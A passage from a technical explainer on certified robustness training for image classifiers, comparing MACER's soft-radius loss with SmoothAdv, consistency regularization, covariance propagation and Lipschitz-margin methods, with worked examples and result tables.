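| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 2.7 |

The total loss jumps from 0.7 to 12.6 when an image goes from just misclassified to just correctly classified. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, because the indicator that switches the radius term on has a derivative of zero. Cross-entropy moves the image across the decision boundary, and then the radius term takes effect. But the value of the loss is a poor guide to how well the network is doing, and it is a very loose upper bound on an error that never exceeds 1.

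The weight updates depend on how fast the loss falls. For the image at 0.9, raising the correct label's average by 0.01 and lowering the runner-up's by the same amount reduces the cross-entropy by 0.011 and the radius term by about 0.18, about 16 times as much. The same gain of 0.01 for the misclassified image at 0.3 reduces its loss by only 0.033. Raising the correct label's average from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the cross-entropy but reduces the radius term by 2.3.

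### Default settings

Zhai and colleagues use γ = 8 and β = 16 in all their main experiments. On CIFAR-10 they draw 16 noisy copies per image and train for 440 epochs, or passes through the training set. On ImageNet, where each copy costs far more, they draw 2 and train for 120 epochs. The networks are the same as those of Cohen and colleagues. Only λ varies with the noise level:

| Dataset | σ | λ | Weight on the gap (λσ/2) |
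|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 12 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0, then 12 | 0, then 6.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 6 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last column matters because σ multiplies λ in the loss, so the same λ has a stronger effect at higher noise levels. The radius term has by far the heaviest weight on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, where it is almost 48 for a barely correct image. In that setting, the network first trains without the radius term, and λ is set to 12 only after the learning rate drops. Sun and colleagues later measured MACER's largest loss of clean accuracy relative to Gaussian training in the same setting.

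Jeong and Shin count four hyperparameters in MACER and two in their own method. Zhai and colleagues tested each of the four separately on CIFAR-10 and found that a larger λ lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii.

### Certification after training

MACER uses the soft radius only in training. To certify the trained network, Zhai and colleagues discard the softmax probabilities and use the code of Cohen and colleagues, which counts hard votes. A soft radius that approximates the certified radius poorly can therefore produce a worse network, but it doesn't affect whether the guarantee holds.

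Zhai and colleagues describe how to certify the soft smoothed classifier instead, but the statistical bound it needs limits the radius. A hard vote is 0 or 1, so the exact Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the count. Softmax probabilities can take any value in between and need a more general bound. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the measured average, about 0.006 with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, so even a perfect average of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.994 and a radius of 2.5σ. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance, raises that maximum to about 3.6σ, still below the 3.8σ for hard votes. Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 networks both ways, using the Bernstein bound for soft smoothing, and hard smoothing consistently gave the larger radii.

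### What training costs

Zhai and colleagues timed three methods on the same machine at σ = 0.25, with one P100 graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian training | 31 | 150 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian training | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 |
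| ImageNet | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 |

On CIFAR-10, a MACER epoch takes 16 times as long as an epoch of Gaussian training, as expected with 16 noisy copies instead of one. Computing the radius term adds almost no time. SmoothAdv is slower per epoch than MACER because its CIFAR-10 configuration runs ten attack steps on eight noisy copies. Zhai and colleagues chose that configuration for its high ACR, and one with fewer steps would train faster.

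MACER's longer schedule uses up much of the time it saves per epoch. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, criticize MACER for needing about three times as many epochs as other methods. A shorter run of 150 epochs took 21 hours and reached an ACR of 0.531 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv in 83 hours and 0.556 for MACER's full run.

Jeong and Shin timed the methods again on a different graphics processor at σ = 0.5. Gaussian training took 4.6 hours, MACER 14.1 and SmoothAdv 23.1. The order is the same as in the original comparison, but MACER took only 3 times as long as Gaussian training, down from 47 times, so neither ratio can be assumed to hold for other hardware and settings. They also measured peak memory, which was 9.4 gigabytes for MACER and about 3 for each of the others. MACER probably uses more because its averaging makes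 the loss depend on all 16 copies of an image together, so a straightforward implementation holds the network's intermediate values for every copy until backpropagation has finished.

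## Where the soft radius departs from the certified one

MACER trains on the soft radius, which is computed from softmax probabilities on noisy copies of an image. Certification counts only the top label on each copy, so the margin by which that label leads has no effect. The two radii can therefore differ widely on the same image.

### Errors in both directions

If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of an input, that label wins every vote. The exact certified radius is therefore infinite, and certification with 100,000 samples returns about 3.8σ. The soft radius uses the average probability, which is only 0.6, so it equals σΦ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25σ.

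Suppose the network assigns the correct label a probability of nearly 1.0 on 45% of the noisy copies and 0.49 on the rest. The average is 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.55 × 0.49, or 0.72, so the soft radius is 0.58σ. But the correct label wins only 45% of the votes, so the smoothed classifier returns the other label and the certified radius is zero.

If the correct label wins a share v of the votes between two classes, its average probability can lie anywhere from v/2 to (1 + v)/2. It is near the low end when the network is barely right on the copies it classifies correctly and fully confident on the ones it gets wrong. It is near the high end when the network is fully confident on the correct copies and barely wrong on the rest. A vote share of 0.9 gives a certified radius of 1.28σ, but the soft radius could be anything from 0 to 1.64σ.

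In the first example, the certified radius cannot increase any further, but the gap ξ is only 0.51, far below MACER's hinge at 8, so the radius term still rewards higher confidence. In the second, MACER treats a misclassified image as correct and applies the radius term to it, while the cross-entropy is only 0.33. The gradient still points in a useful direction. The softmax output barely changes for copies already near 1.0, so almost all of the gradient comes from the copies at 0.49, where a small increase wins votes.

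### Jeong and Shin's objection

Jeong and Shin object to soft smoothing because of cases like the first example. A network reaches the largest possible certified radius if it returns the same label on every noisy copy, even when its confidence isn't near 1. They argue that replacing votes with probabilities therefore rules out many optimal networks.

Their evidence comes from one test image in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They ran 10,000 noisy copies of it through networks trained with several methods. For each copy, they subtracted the log-probability of the strongest wrong label from that of the correct label, which gives the gap between the network's raw outputs for the two labels. A copy votes for the correct label if its gap is positive, and the size of the gap doesn't affect certification. MACER's gaps spread over much larger values than those of the other methods. Their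 own method, consistency regularization, penalizes disagreement between noisy copies and produced lower, more consistent gaps.

The comparison shows that MACER's network was more confident on that image than certification required, but not that the extra confidence reduced the radius or accuracy. Jeong and Shin attribute this confidence to the soft radius, which they say drives the outputs to arbitrarily large values, but the hinge makes the gradient of that term zero once ξ reaches γ. Their objection also applies to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence rises and which Gaussian training and consistency regularization use too.

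### What a larger β changes

Zhai and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, since the soft radius approaches the hard one as the inverse temperature β grows. The table applies a larger β to the two examples, keeping the network's outputs fixed and using exact averages:

| β | Average, first example | Soft radius | Average, second example | Soft radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.72 | 0.58σ |
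| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97σ | 0.70 | 0.53σ |
| 16 | 0.998 | 2.96σ | 0.64 | 0.36σ |
| 64 | almost 1 | 6.8σ | 0.49 | 0 |
| Votes | 1 | infinite | 0.45 | 0 |

MACER's default of β = 16 removes most of the error in the first example but not in the second. Outputs that are almost tied need a much larger β. In the second example, the vote gives the wrong label, and the soft smoothed classifier matches it only when β exceeds about 58.

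At β = 16, the radius term needs far less confidence than Jeong and Shin suggest in their objection. With two classes, ξ reaches the hinge when the average probability is about 0.99997. This requires a gap between the two outputs of 10.4 on every copy at β = 1, but only 0.65 at β = 16. Ordinary softmax would give a probability of only 0.66 for a gap of 0.65.

One possible reason MACER's gaps were so large is that a single misclassified copy among 16 keeps the average below 0.97. The radius term then stays active, and raising the correct label's output on that copy may also raise it on the other 15.

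But a large β brings back the problem with counting votes. The slope of a softmax probability is more than a tenth of its maximum only where the two leading outputs differ by less than about 3.6/β. This limit is 3.6 at β = 1, 0.23 at β = 16 and 0.06 at β = 64. Copies with a larger difference contribute little gradient, even if the network gets them badly wrong.

Zhai and colleagues tested seven values of β on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, with 16 noise draws, γ = 8 and λ = 12, they measured:

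| β | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 | Certified accuracy at r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.712 |
| 32 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.705 |
| 64 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.579 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 lowers clean accuracy by seven points and raises certified accuracy at r = 1.5 by three. Clean accuracy then barely changes up to β = 32 and drops sharply at β = 64. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy stays between 0.79 and 0.81 up to β = 32 and falls to 0.74 at β = 64.

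Zhai and colleagues conclude that a larger β gives better results. They liken this to a finding by Salman and colleagues, but that was only a conjecture. At σ = 0.25 the ACR partly supports their conclusion, rising from 0.513 at β = 1 to 0.556 at β = 16. At σ = 0.5 it peaks at β = 2, but the differences between β = 2 and β = 32 are too small to rank the settings, since the figures probably come from 500 test images. Sun and colleagues also prove that ACR is extremely sensitive to gains on easy images, so a small rise is weak evidence of improvement on harder ones.

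The drop in clean accuracy from 0.67 to 0.60 is due to the large λ as well as to β = 16. The sweep used λ = 12, while the main model for σ = 0.5 uses λ = 4. That model also has β = 16, but its clean accuracy is 0.66 and its ACR is 0.726, so it nearly matches the clean accuracy of β = 1 and has a higher ACR. The slope of softmax is proportional to β when outputs are nearly tied, so raising β at a fixed λ also strengthens the radius term on copies with nearly tied outputs. A fair comparison would retune λ for each β.

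### Bias from a few noise draws

The soft radius is defined with exact averages, but a training step has only k noisy copies. It averages their probabilities and then applies Φ⁻¹. The average is correct in expectation, but Φ⁻¹ of the average is not, because Φ⁻¹ is curved. Above 0.5 it bends upwards, so an average that happens to be too high raises the result by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. If the probability has mean p and variance V across noisy copies, the expected error is roughly

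(V/2k) · Φ⁻¹(p)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))²

This is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5. When the correct label has a majority, MACER therefore tends to overestimate Φ⁻¹ for that label and underestimate it for the runner-up, and both errors make ξ too large. The approximation holds when k is large enough for the average to stay close to p.

Suppose the correct label gets 0.99 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.1 on the other 10%, again with two classes. The exact average is 0.901 and the exact soft radius is 1.29σ. Counting the radius as zero whenever the sampled average favours the wrong label, the expected estimate is:

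| Noise draws (k) | Expected soft radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09σ |
| 2 | 1.90σ |
| 4 | 1.74σ |
| 16 | 1.43σ |
| Exact average | 1.29σ |

The estimated soft radius is too high because a small sample of noisy copies often misses the ones the classifier gets wrong. This bias affects training but not certification, which draws fresh noise and uses a lower confidence bound. It is likely to be larger on ImageNet, where MACER uses only two noisy copies per image.

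A single draw causes a more serious problem. MACER switches the radius term off for an image if the network mislabels its only copy, so the term never acts directly on a copy that loses a vote. It only raises the network's confidence on copies that are already labelled correctly, which wins no votes.

With two draws, the radius term can act on a low-scoring copy. In the example, 18% of pairs contain one copy at 0.99 and one at 0.1. Their average is 0.545, so the radius term is active, and its gradient is about nine times as strong on the copy at 0.1 as on the copy at 0.99.

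The results for different numbers of draws fit this explanation. These are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with β = 16 and λ = 12:

| Noise draws (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.665 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.699 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.712 |

With one draw, MACER does worse than Gaussian training, which also uses one draw but has no radius term. Zhai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.65 and an ACR of 0.491 for Gaussian training. A second draw restores most of MACER's clean accuracy, and further draws raise certified accuracy at larger radii but not clean accuracy.

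At σ = 0.25 a single draw does much less damage, with a clean accuracy of 0.77 and an ACR of 0.448. The same λ gives the radius term only half the weight, because σ multiplies that term. More draws reduce the random error in the gradient as well as the bias, so the sweep can't separate the two effects.

### Soft outputs at certification

Zhai and colleagues certified their nine CIFAR-10 networks with both soft and hard smoothing. The hard certificates stayed larger even when they raised β until the softmax probabilities became votes. The two classifiers are then identical, so the remaining difference must come from the looser Bernstein bound used for the soft certificates. With 100,000 samples and a vote share of 0.9, the looser bound reduces the certified radius by about 0.005σ.

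More recent work chooses the map from outputs to probabilities at certification, without retraining the network. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) compares three maps. Hard voting gives the widest margin between labels but can have a high variance. If a probability stays near 0.5 across noisy copies of the input, its variance is small, but the votes flip between 0 and 1 and have the largest variance possible, 0.25. Softmax avoids this but narrows the margin.

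Sparsemax, the third map, returns the probability vector closest to the raw outputs. When there are two labels whose outputs differ by d, it gives the label with the larger output a probability of (1 + d)/2 until d reaches 1, and exactly 1 from then on. Softmax gives that label 0.73 when d is 1 and never reaches 1.

For each image, their procedure tries all three maps at 50 temperatures (the temperature is 1/β) on a first set of noisy copies. It keeps the combination with the largest radius after the Bernstein correction, then certifies with fresh copies. They applied it to a classifier by Carlini and colleagues (2023), which puts a denoiser in front of a vision transformer, an image-recognition network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.8%, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 29.9% to 32.4%. On ImageNet at the same noise level, clean accuracy rose from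 74.4% to 78.2%.

This seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues, who found hard certificates consistently larger. But they used the one-probability formula, which works poorly for soft outputs because softmax spreads the remaining probability over many labels. If the top label averages 0.48 and the runner-up 0.12, that formula gives no certificate. Delattre and colleagues use the two-probability formula, which gives a radius of 0.56σ in the same case, and they also choose the temperature separately for each image.

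Because the map is selected separately for each image, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier only with that image's map. Running the whole procedure on a perturbed copy might select a different map, which the certificate doesn't cover. Delattre and colleagues leave combining their procedure with margin-maximizing training to future work, so their results don't show whether a different map would improve a loss like MACER's.

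Soft outputs could also allow a larger radius than the standard formula gives. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* derives one for soft classifiers whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. This limit rules out the usual worst case, a jump from 0 to 1, and replaces it with a ramp of width 1/L. The larger radius doesn't apply to hard votes because they always jump between 0 and 1.

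The gain depends on the ramp's width relative to the noise. In the paper's illustration, with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the ramp is about 2σ wide, and the radius grows by about 18% for probabilities near one half. For a 110-layer residual network trained at σ = 0.5, the kind MACER uses on CIFAR-10, the paper estimates a local L of 19. The ramp would then be about 0.1σ wide and the gain below 0.1%.

Even that gain would not be certified, because the estimate comes from a gradient search that can miss the steepest point. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a guaranteed bound on L, but for this network that bound is about 9.7 billion.

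## Other surrogates: adversarial examples, consistency, covariances and Lipschitz bounds

MACER approximates the certified radius with softmax probabilities and maximizes that approximation. To enlarge the radius, SmoothAdv instead trains on adversarial examples, consistency regularization penalizes differing predictions on noisy copies of the same input, and covariance propagation calculates the effect of the noise rather than sampling it. Certified radius maximization uses neither noise nor votes, so it can help show whether clean accuracy falls because training has to approximate votes.

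### SmoothAdv: training at the worst nearby point

SmoothAdv uses an attack of fixed size ε and never computes a radius. If the smoothed classifier is still correct at the worst point within ε of an image, its robust radius at that image is at least ε. Salman and colleagues search for that point and train on noisy copies of it.

Write F_y for the softmax probability that the network gives the correct label y. The attack looks for

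x̂ = the point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that maximizes −log E[F_y(x′ + δ)], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

This is the cross-entropy of the soft smoothed classifier. The logarithm doesn't change which point is worst, so x̂ is the point where the correct label has the lowest average probability.

Cohen and colleagues had suggested an objective that looks almost the same, E[−log F_y(x′ + δ)], and found that attacks based on it did not work well. It averages the logarithms, as Gaussian training does, instead of taking the logarithm of the average, as MACER does. Suppose an attacker compares two points in a two-class problem, using ten noisy copies of each:

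| Probability of the correct label | Log of the average | Average of the logs | Votes for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on nine copies, 0.000001 on one | 0.21 | 1.48 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.45 on all ten | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |

Both losses are negative logarithms, so the attacker picks the point with the higher value. With the average of the logs, that is the point in the top row, because one badly misjudged copy dominates the average, even though the smoothed classifier is still right there. With the log of the average, the attacker picks the point where the smoothed classifier fails.

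With a single noise draw, the two objectives are identical. Salman and colleagues found that their attack with one draw was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, and that it grew stronger with more draws, up to about 128. That many draws would take too much compute during training, where they used one to eight on CIFAR-10 and only one on ImageNet. The two objectives were therefore the same in their ImageNet training.

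One training step with the standard attack, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch and k noise vectors for each image. Set x̂ = x.
2. Run the network on the k noisy copies of x̂, average the probabilities of the correct label, and backpropagate the negative logarithm to the image.
3. Move x̂ by a step of size 2ε/T in the direction that raises this loss. If x̂ is now more than ε from x, pull it back to that distance.
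4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x̂ has moved T times, with the same noise vectors each time.
5. Add those noise vectors to the final x̂ and update the weights to reduce (1/k) Σᵢ −log F_y(x̂ + δᵢ).

The weight update in step 5 uses the average of the logs, and only the attack uses the log of the average. Each training step needs k(T + 1) forward and backward passes per image, or 88 with ten attack steps (T = 10) and eight noise draws (k = 8).

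SmoothAdv attacks the image before computing the cross-entropy, which lets an ordinary loss reward a large radius. For a linear classifier, an attack of size ε lowers the probability of the correct label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, an image at 0.99 drops to 0.63 and one at 0.999 drops to 0.86. If we treat these vote shares as softmax probabilities, improving from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.32 at the attacked image, compared with 0.009 at the original. An image at 0.6 drops to 0.04. Because SmoothAdv has no separate loss term for the unattacked image, classifying that image correctly does not in itself lower the loss.

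Salman and colleagues tried attack sizes ε from 0.25 to 2.0 and found that a larger ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. They also saw small drops in clean accuracy, which they attributed to adversarial training in general. Jeong and Shin measured a larger drop on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where clean accuracy was 64.4% for a model with ε = 1.0 and 53.1% for one with ε of about 2.0, although the two models also differ in their number of noise draws.

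Attacking the base classifier instead of the smoothed one takes less compute, but models trained on the resulting adversarial examples, with or without added noise, had noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv models.

### Consistency regularization: penalizing disagreement

Jeong and Shin begin with the same split as MACER, into a classification error and a robustness error. They then replace the robustness error with something larger but simpler. For a target radius r,

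1[g(x) = y and R < r] ≤ 1[σΦ⁻¹(p_A) < r] = 1[p_A < Φ(r/σ)]

The left side is the robustness error. The right side drops the condition that the label is correct and counts every image on which the votes are too divided. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, for example, that means every image whose leading label gets less than 84% of the votes. Because the right side doesn't depend on the correct label y, training can reduce it just by making the predictions on noisy copies agree.

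If the network's output is the same on every noisy copy, p_A is 1 and the right side is zero. The training loss pushes towards this condition by comparing each prediction with the average prediction. Write F(x + δᵢ) for the vector of softmax probabilities on one copy, F̄ for its average over the k copies, and CE(q, p) = −Σ q_c log p_c for the cross-entropy of p against a target q. The loss for one image is

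(1/k) Σᵢ [ CE(y, F(x + δᵢ)) + λ · CE(F̄, F(x + δᵢ)) ]

A training step draws two noisy copies of each image, runs the network on both, averages the two predictions, and takes one gradient step on this loss. It needs no inner attack, and because it doesn't use Φ⁻¹, no term diverges as p_A approaches 1. Two draws work nearly as well as more. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, going from two draws to eight raised the ACR from 1.750 to 1.771 and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.9%.

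Averaged over the copies, the consistency term is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from F̄ plus the entropy of F̄. The divergence is zero when all the predictions agree, and the entropy is zero only when the average prediction is certain. The entropy matters in practice because, when Jeong and Shin used the divergence alone, large values of λ often pushed predictions towards equal probabilities for all labels, which also reduces the divergence. But penalizing the entropy also rewards confidence, which they criticize in soft smoothing.

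Under the paper's decomposition, a single noise draw makes the divergence vanish but leaves the entropy, so the term would still reward confidence but would no longer measure disagreement. This contradicts the paper's statement that the term itself vanishes.

A two-class example with two noisy copies shows what the weight λ does:

| Probability of the correct label on the two copies | Label loss | Consistency term | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 |
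|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.41 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 2.63 | 8.8 |

At λ = 1, a split prediction has a slightly lower loss than a unanimous wrong one. Above λ = 1.25 the order reverses, and at λ = 20 the split prediction's loss is almost three times as large, so changing a split prediction to a unanimous wrong one greatly lowers the loss. MACER doesn't provide this incentive because its radius term applies only to images that are already classified correctly.

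Taken to the extreme, the cheapest way to make predictions consistent is to give every image the same label. Jeong and Shin varied λ on MNIST at σ = 1.0 (accuracies in %):

| λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 | Certified accuracy at r = 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 10.8 | 1.620 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 20.6 | 1.741 |
| 20 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 26.8 | 1.750 |
| 35 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 31.4 | 1.654 |
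| 40 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0.432 |

At λ = 40 accuracy is at the level of chance and doesn't depend on the radius. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network has probably learned to classify every image as a 1. All 100,000 votes then agree on every image, and every true 1 gets the maximum radius of about 3.8σ. Multiplying 0.1135 by 3.8 gives 0.43, the measured ACR.

Jeong and Shin regard this limit as desirable in a trade-off term, since λ covers the whole range from accuracy to robustness. But the transition is abrupt, with accuracy falling by 15 points up to λ = 35 and by another 70 between λ = 35 and λ = 40. The ACR is a poor early indicator of this drop, because at λ = 35 it is still higher than without the term.

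Stability training, a 2019 method, compares the prediction on a noisy copy with the prediction on the clean image and computes the label loss only on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, its accuracy had already collapsed to chance at λ = 5, whereas consistency regularization kept a clean accuracy of 75.9% at λ = 20, close to the 76.6% of Gaussian training.

### Covariance propagation: calculating the noise instead of sampling it

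Both SmoothAdv and consistency regularization run the network on sampled noise. In *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) instead describe the noisy image by a mean and a covariance matrix, calculate how each layer changes them, and compute the radius from the result.

Suppose the network's outputs under noise follow a Gaussian distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. Let c be the label with the highest mean and b the runner-up. The difference between their outputs is then also Gaussian, and the probability that c beats b is

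p = Φ( (μ_c − μ_b) / √(Σ_cc + Σ_bb − 2Σ_cb) )

Putting this into the radius formula makes Φ⁻¹ cancel Φ:

R = σ (μ_c − μ_b) / √(Σ_cc + Σ_bb − 2Σ_cb)

For example, if the mean outputs differ by 2 and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.4, the radius is about 1.4σ. The formula has no softmax because p is the probability of winning a vote, not an average confidence. It also has no steep slope near p = 1, but it relies on assumptions about the distribution of the outputs.

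With more than two labels, p is too high even if the outputs are exactly Gaussian, because a label must beat every other label to win a vote, not just the runner-up. If the correct label beats each of two other labels on 84% of noisy copies, it may win only 68% of the votes. The certified radius would then be about 0.5σ, while the formula gives 1.0σ.

The calculation starts from the input noise, whose covariance is σ²I, and treats each kind of layer separately:

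- **Convolution.** A linear layer with weights W turns a covariance Σ into WᵀΣW. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution share inputs, so their noise is correlated, and storing every correlation would take far too much memory. Zhen and colleagues treat the pixels as independent and multiply the covariance by 1 + r_max to compensate, where r_max is an assumed limit on the correlation.
- **ReLU.** The mean has an exact formula. For the covariance they keep the value from before the ReLU, which is an upper bound. An input with mean 0 and variance 1 really comes out with a variance of 0.34, so the bound can be about three times too large.
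- **Pooling.** Average pooling is linear and easy to handle. The maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian, so they replace max pooling with average pooling.
- **Normalization.** They remove batch normalization, because these layers can greatly amplify small changes in their input.

They also assume that all pixels in a layer have the same covariance, which holds for linear networks but not after a ReLU. The Gaussian assumption is exact only for infinitely many channels. The errors build up with depth. In an 18-layer network on ImageNet, their estimate of the spread was 5% above the sampled value at the first layer, 48% at the ninth and 70% at the seventeenth. They certify the trained network by sampling in the usual way, so these errors don't invalidate the final guarantee.

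Each training step passes the mean and covariance of each image through the network once, finds the two highest mean outputs, and computes R. The loss is the cross-entropy of the softmax of the mean outputs plus λ · max(Γ − R, 0), where Γ is a threshold like MACER's γ. The weight λ, which balances accuracy against radius, is zero for the first 100 of 200 epochs on the smaller datasets and 4.0 after that.

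Zhen and colleagues report these results, with clean accuracy in % before the slash and ACR after it. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Places365 contains photos of scenes.

| Dataset | σ | Gaussian training | MACER | Covariance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 75 / 0.416 | 81 / 0.556 | 80 / 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65 / 0.491 | 66 / 0.726 | 58 / 0.543 |
| SVHN | 0.25 | 90 / 0.469 | 86 / 0.540 | 89 / 0.509 |
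| SVHN | 0.5 | 67 / 0.434 | 61 / 0.538 | 67 / 0.475 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 58 / 0.379 | 59 / 0.418 | 64 / 0.425 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 43 / 0.494 | 54 / 0.553 | 52 / 0.560 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 21 / 0.345 | 37 / 0.517 | 38 / 0.519 |
| Places365 | 0.25 | 45 / 0.340 | 46 / 0.359 | 50 / 0.380 |
| Places365 | 0.5 | 43 / 0.484 | 45 / 0.533 | 46 / 0.597 |
| Places365 | 1.0 | 20 / 0.357 | 31 / 0.615 | 32 / 0.622 |

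On ImageNet and Places365 the radius term seems to raise clean accuracy by as much as 17 points, but the baseline is weak. Cohen and colleagues had already reached clean accuracy on ImageNet 3 to 6 points higher than covariance propagation's, depending on the noise level, with plain Gaussian training of a larger network. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also flawed, because the ACRs for Gaussian training and MACER are Zhai and colleagues' published results for a 110-layer network, whereas those for covariance propagation come from an 18-layer one.

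Comparisons within the method are more informative. On Places365 at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 43% without the radius term, 47% with λ = 0.5 and 44% with λ = 1.0, and the ACR also peaked at λ = 0.5. Varying r_max from 0 to 0.4 mattered about as much, giving ACRs between 0.509 and 0.597. A moderate radius term did not reduce clean accuracy in this test, though the starting model may have been poorly trained.

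The main advantage is training speed, about five times that of MACER on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on ImageNet, where MACER already uses few noise draws. Zhen and colleagues expect the method to do worse in very deep networks and at high noise levels. They cite the fall in ACR between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 as evidence of the noise problem, but MACER, which doesn't assume Gaussian outputs, has almost as large a fall on ImageNet.

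### Certified radius maximization: margins without noise

A network can also have a certified radius without smoothing if there is a limit on how fast its outputs can change, called its Lipschitz constant. If the correct label's output exceeds another label's by 3, and this gap can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can close it.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, train on this bound and call the method certified radius maximization (CRM). Write z_c for the output for label c, and L_yi for the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_y − z_i. The radius is at least

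R = the minimum over labels i ≠ y of (z_y − z_i) / L_yi

Dividing by L_yi is essential because the lead alone can be misleading. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every lead ten times as large, but it also multiplies every Lipschitz constant by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 survey of such networks, compares an ordinary 56-layer network, whose lead of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, with a network that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24.

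This radius needs no votes and is already differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradient involves only one rival label at a time. CRM therefore uses a smooth minimum:

R_soft = −(1/t) log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−t (z_y − z_i) / L_yi)

Suppose two rival labels have ratios of 0.2 and 0.3. The exact minimum is 0.2, while the smooth minimum with t = 5 is 0.105. The nearer rival contributes 62% of the smooth minimum's gradient and the other contributes 38%. The smooth minimum is never larger than R and is at most log(K − 1)/t smaller, where K is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 with t = 5, this gap can reach 0.44, three times the radius of 0.14 that Fazlyab and colleagues certify there. The smooth minimum is thus a loose estimate of the radius, but certification uses the exact minimum.

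The loss for one image is

cross-entropy − λ · R_soft · 1[the label is correct and R ≤ r₀]

Like MACER's, the radius term applies only to correctly classified images and switches off at a threshold, r₀. Both λ and r₀ control the trade-off between accuracy and radius. A training step runs the network on the unperturbed images, computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for every pair of labels, forms R_soft, and updates the weights. The gradient passes through the Lipschitz bounds as well as the outputs, so a step can enlarge the radius by widening the correct label's lead or by lowering the bounds.

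The quality of the method depends on the Lipschitz bound. The simple bound multiplies the norms of all layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Fazlyab and colleagues tighten it by writing each ReLU as half its input plus a remainder whose slope is at most one half. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖

which is never more than the simple bound ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖. If both layers have norm 2 but their product has norm 1, the bound falls from 4 to 2.5. On MNIST the average constant for a pair of labels fell from 266 to 64. With the simple bound, barely 1% of the test images had a certified radius of 1.58.

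They compared CRM with other methods that certify through Lipschitz bounds. GloRo trains with the simple bound, Local-Lip uses bounds that hold only near each image, and LipConvnet and AOL build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances. "Standard" is ordinary training without a robustness term. Tiny-ImageNet has small images in 200 classes. All figures are in %:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
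|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0 | 0 |
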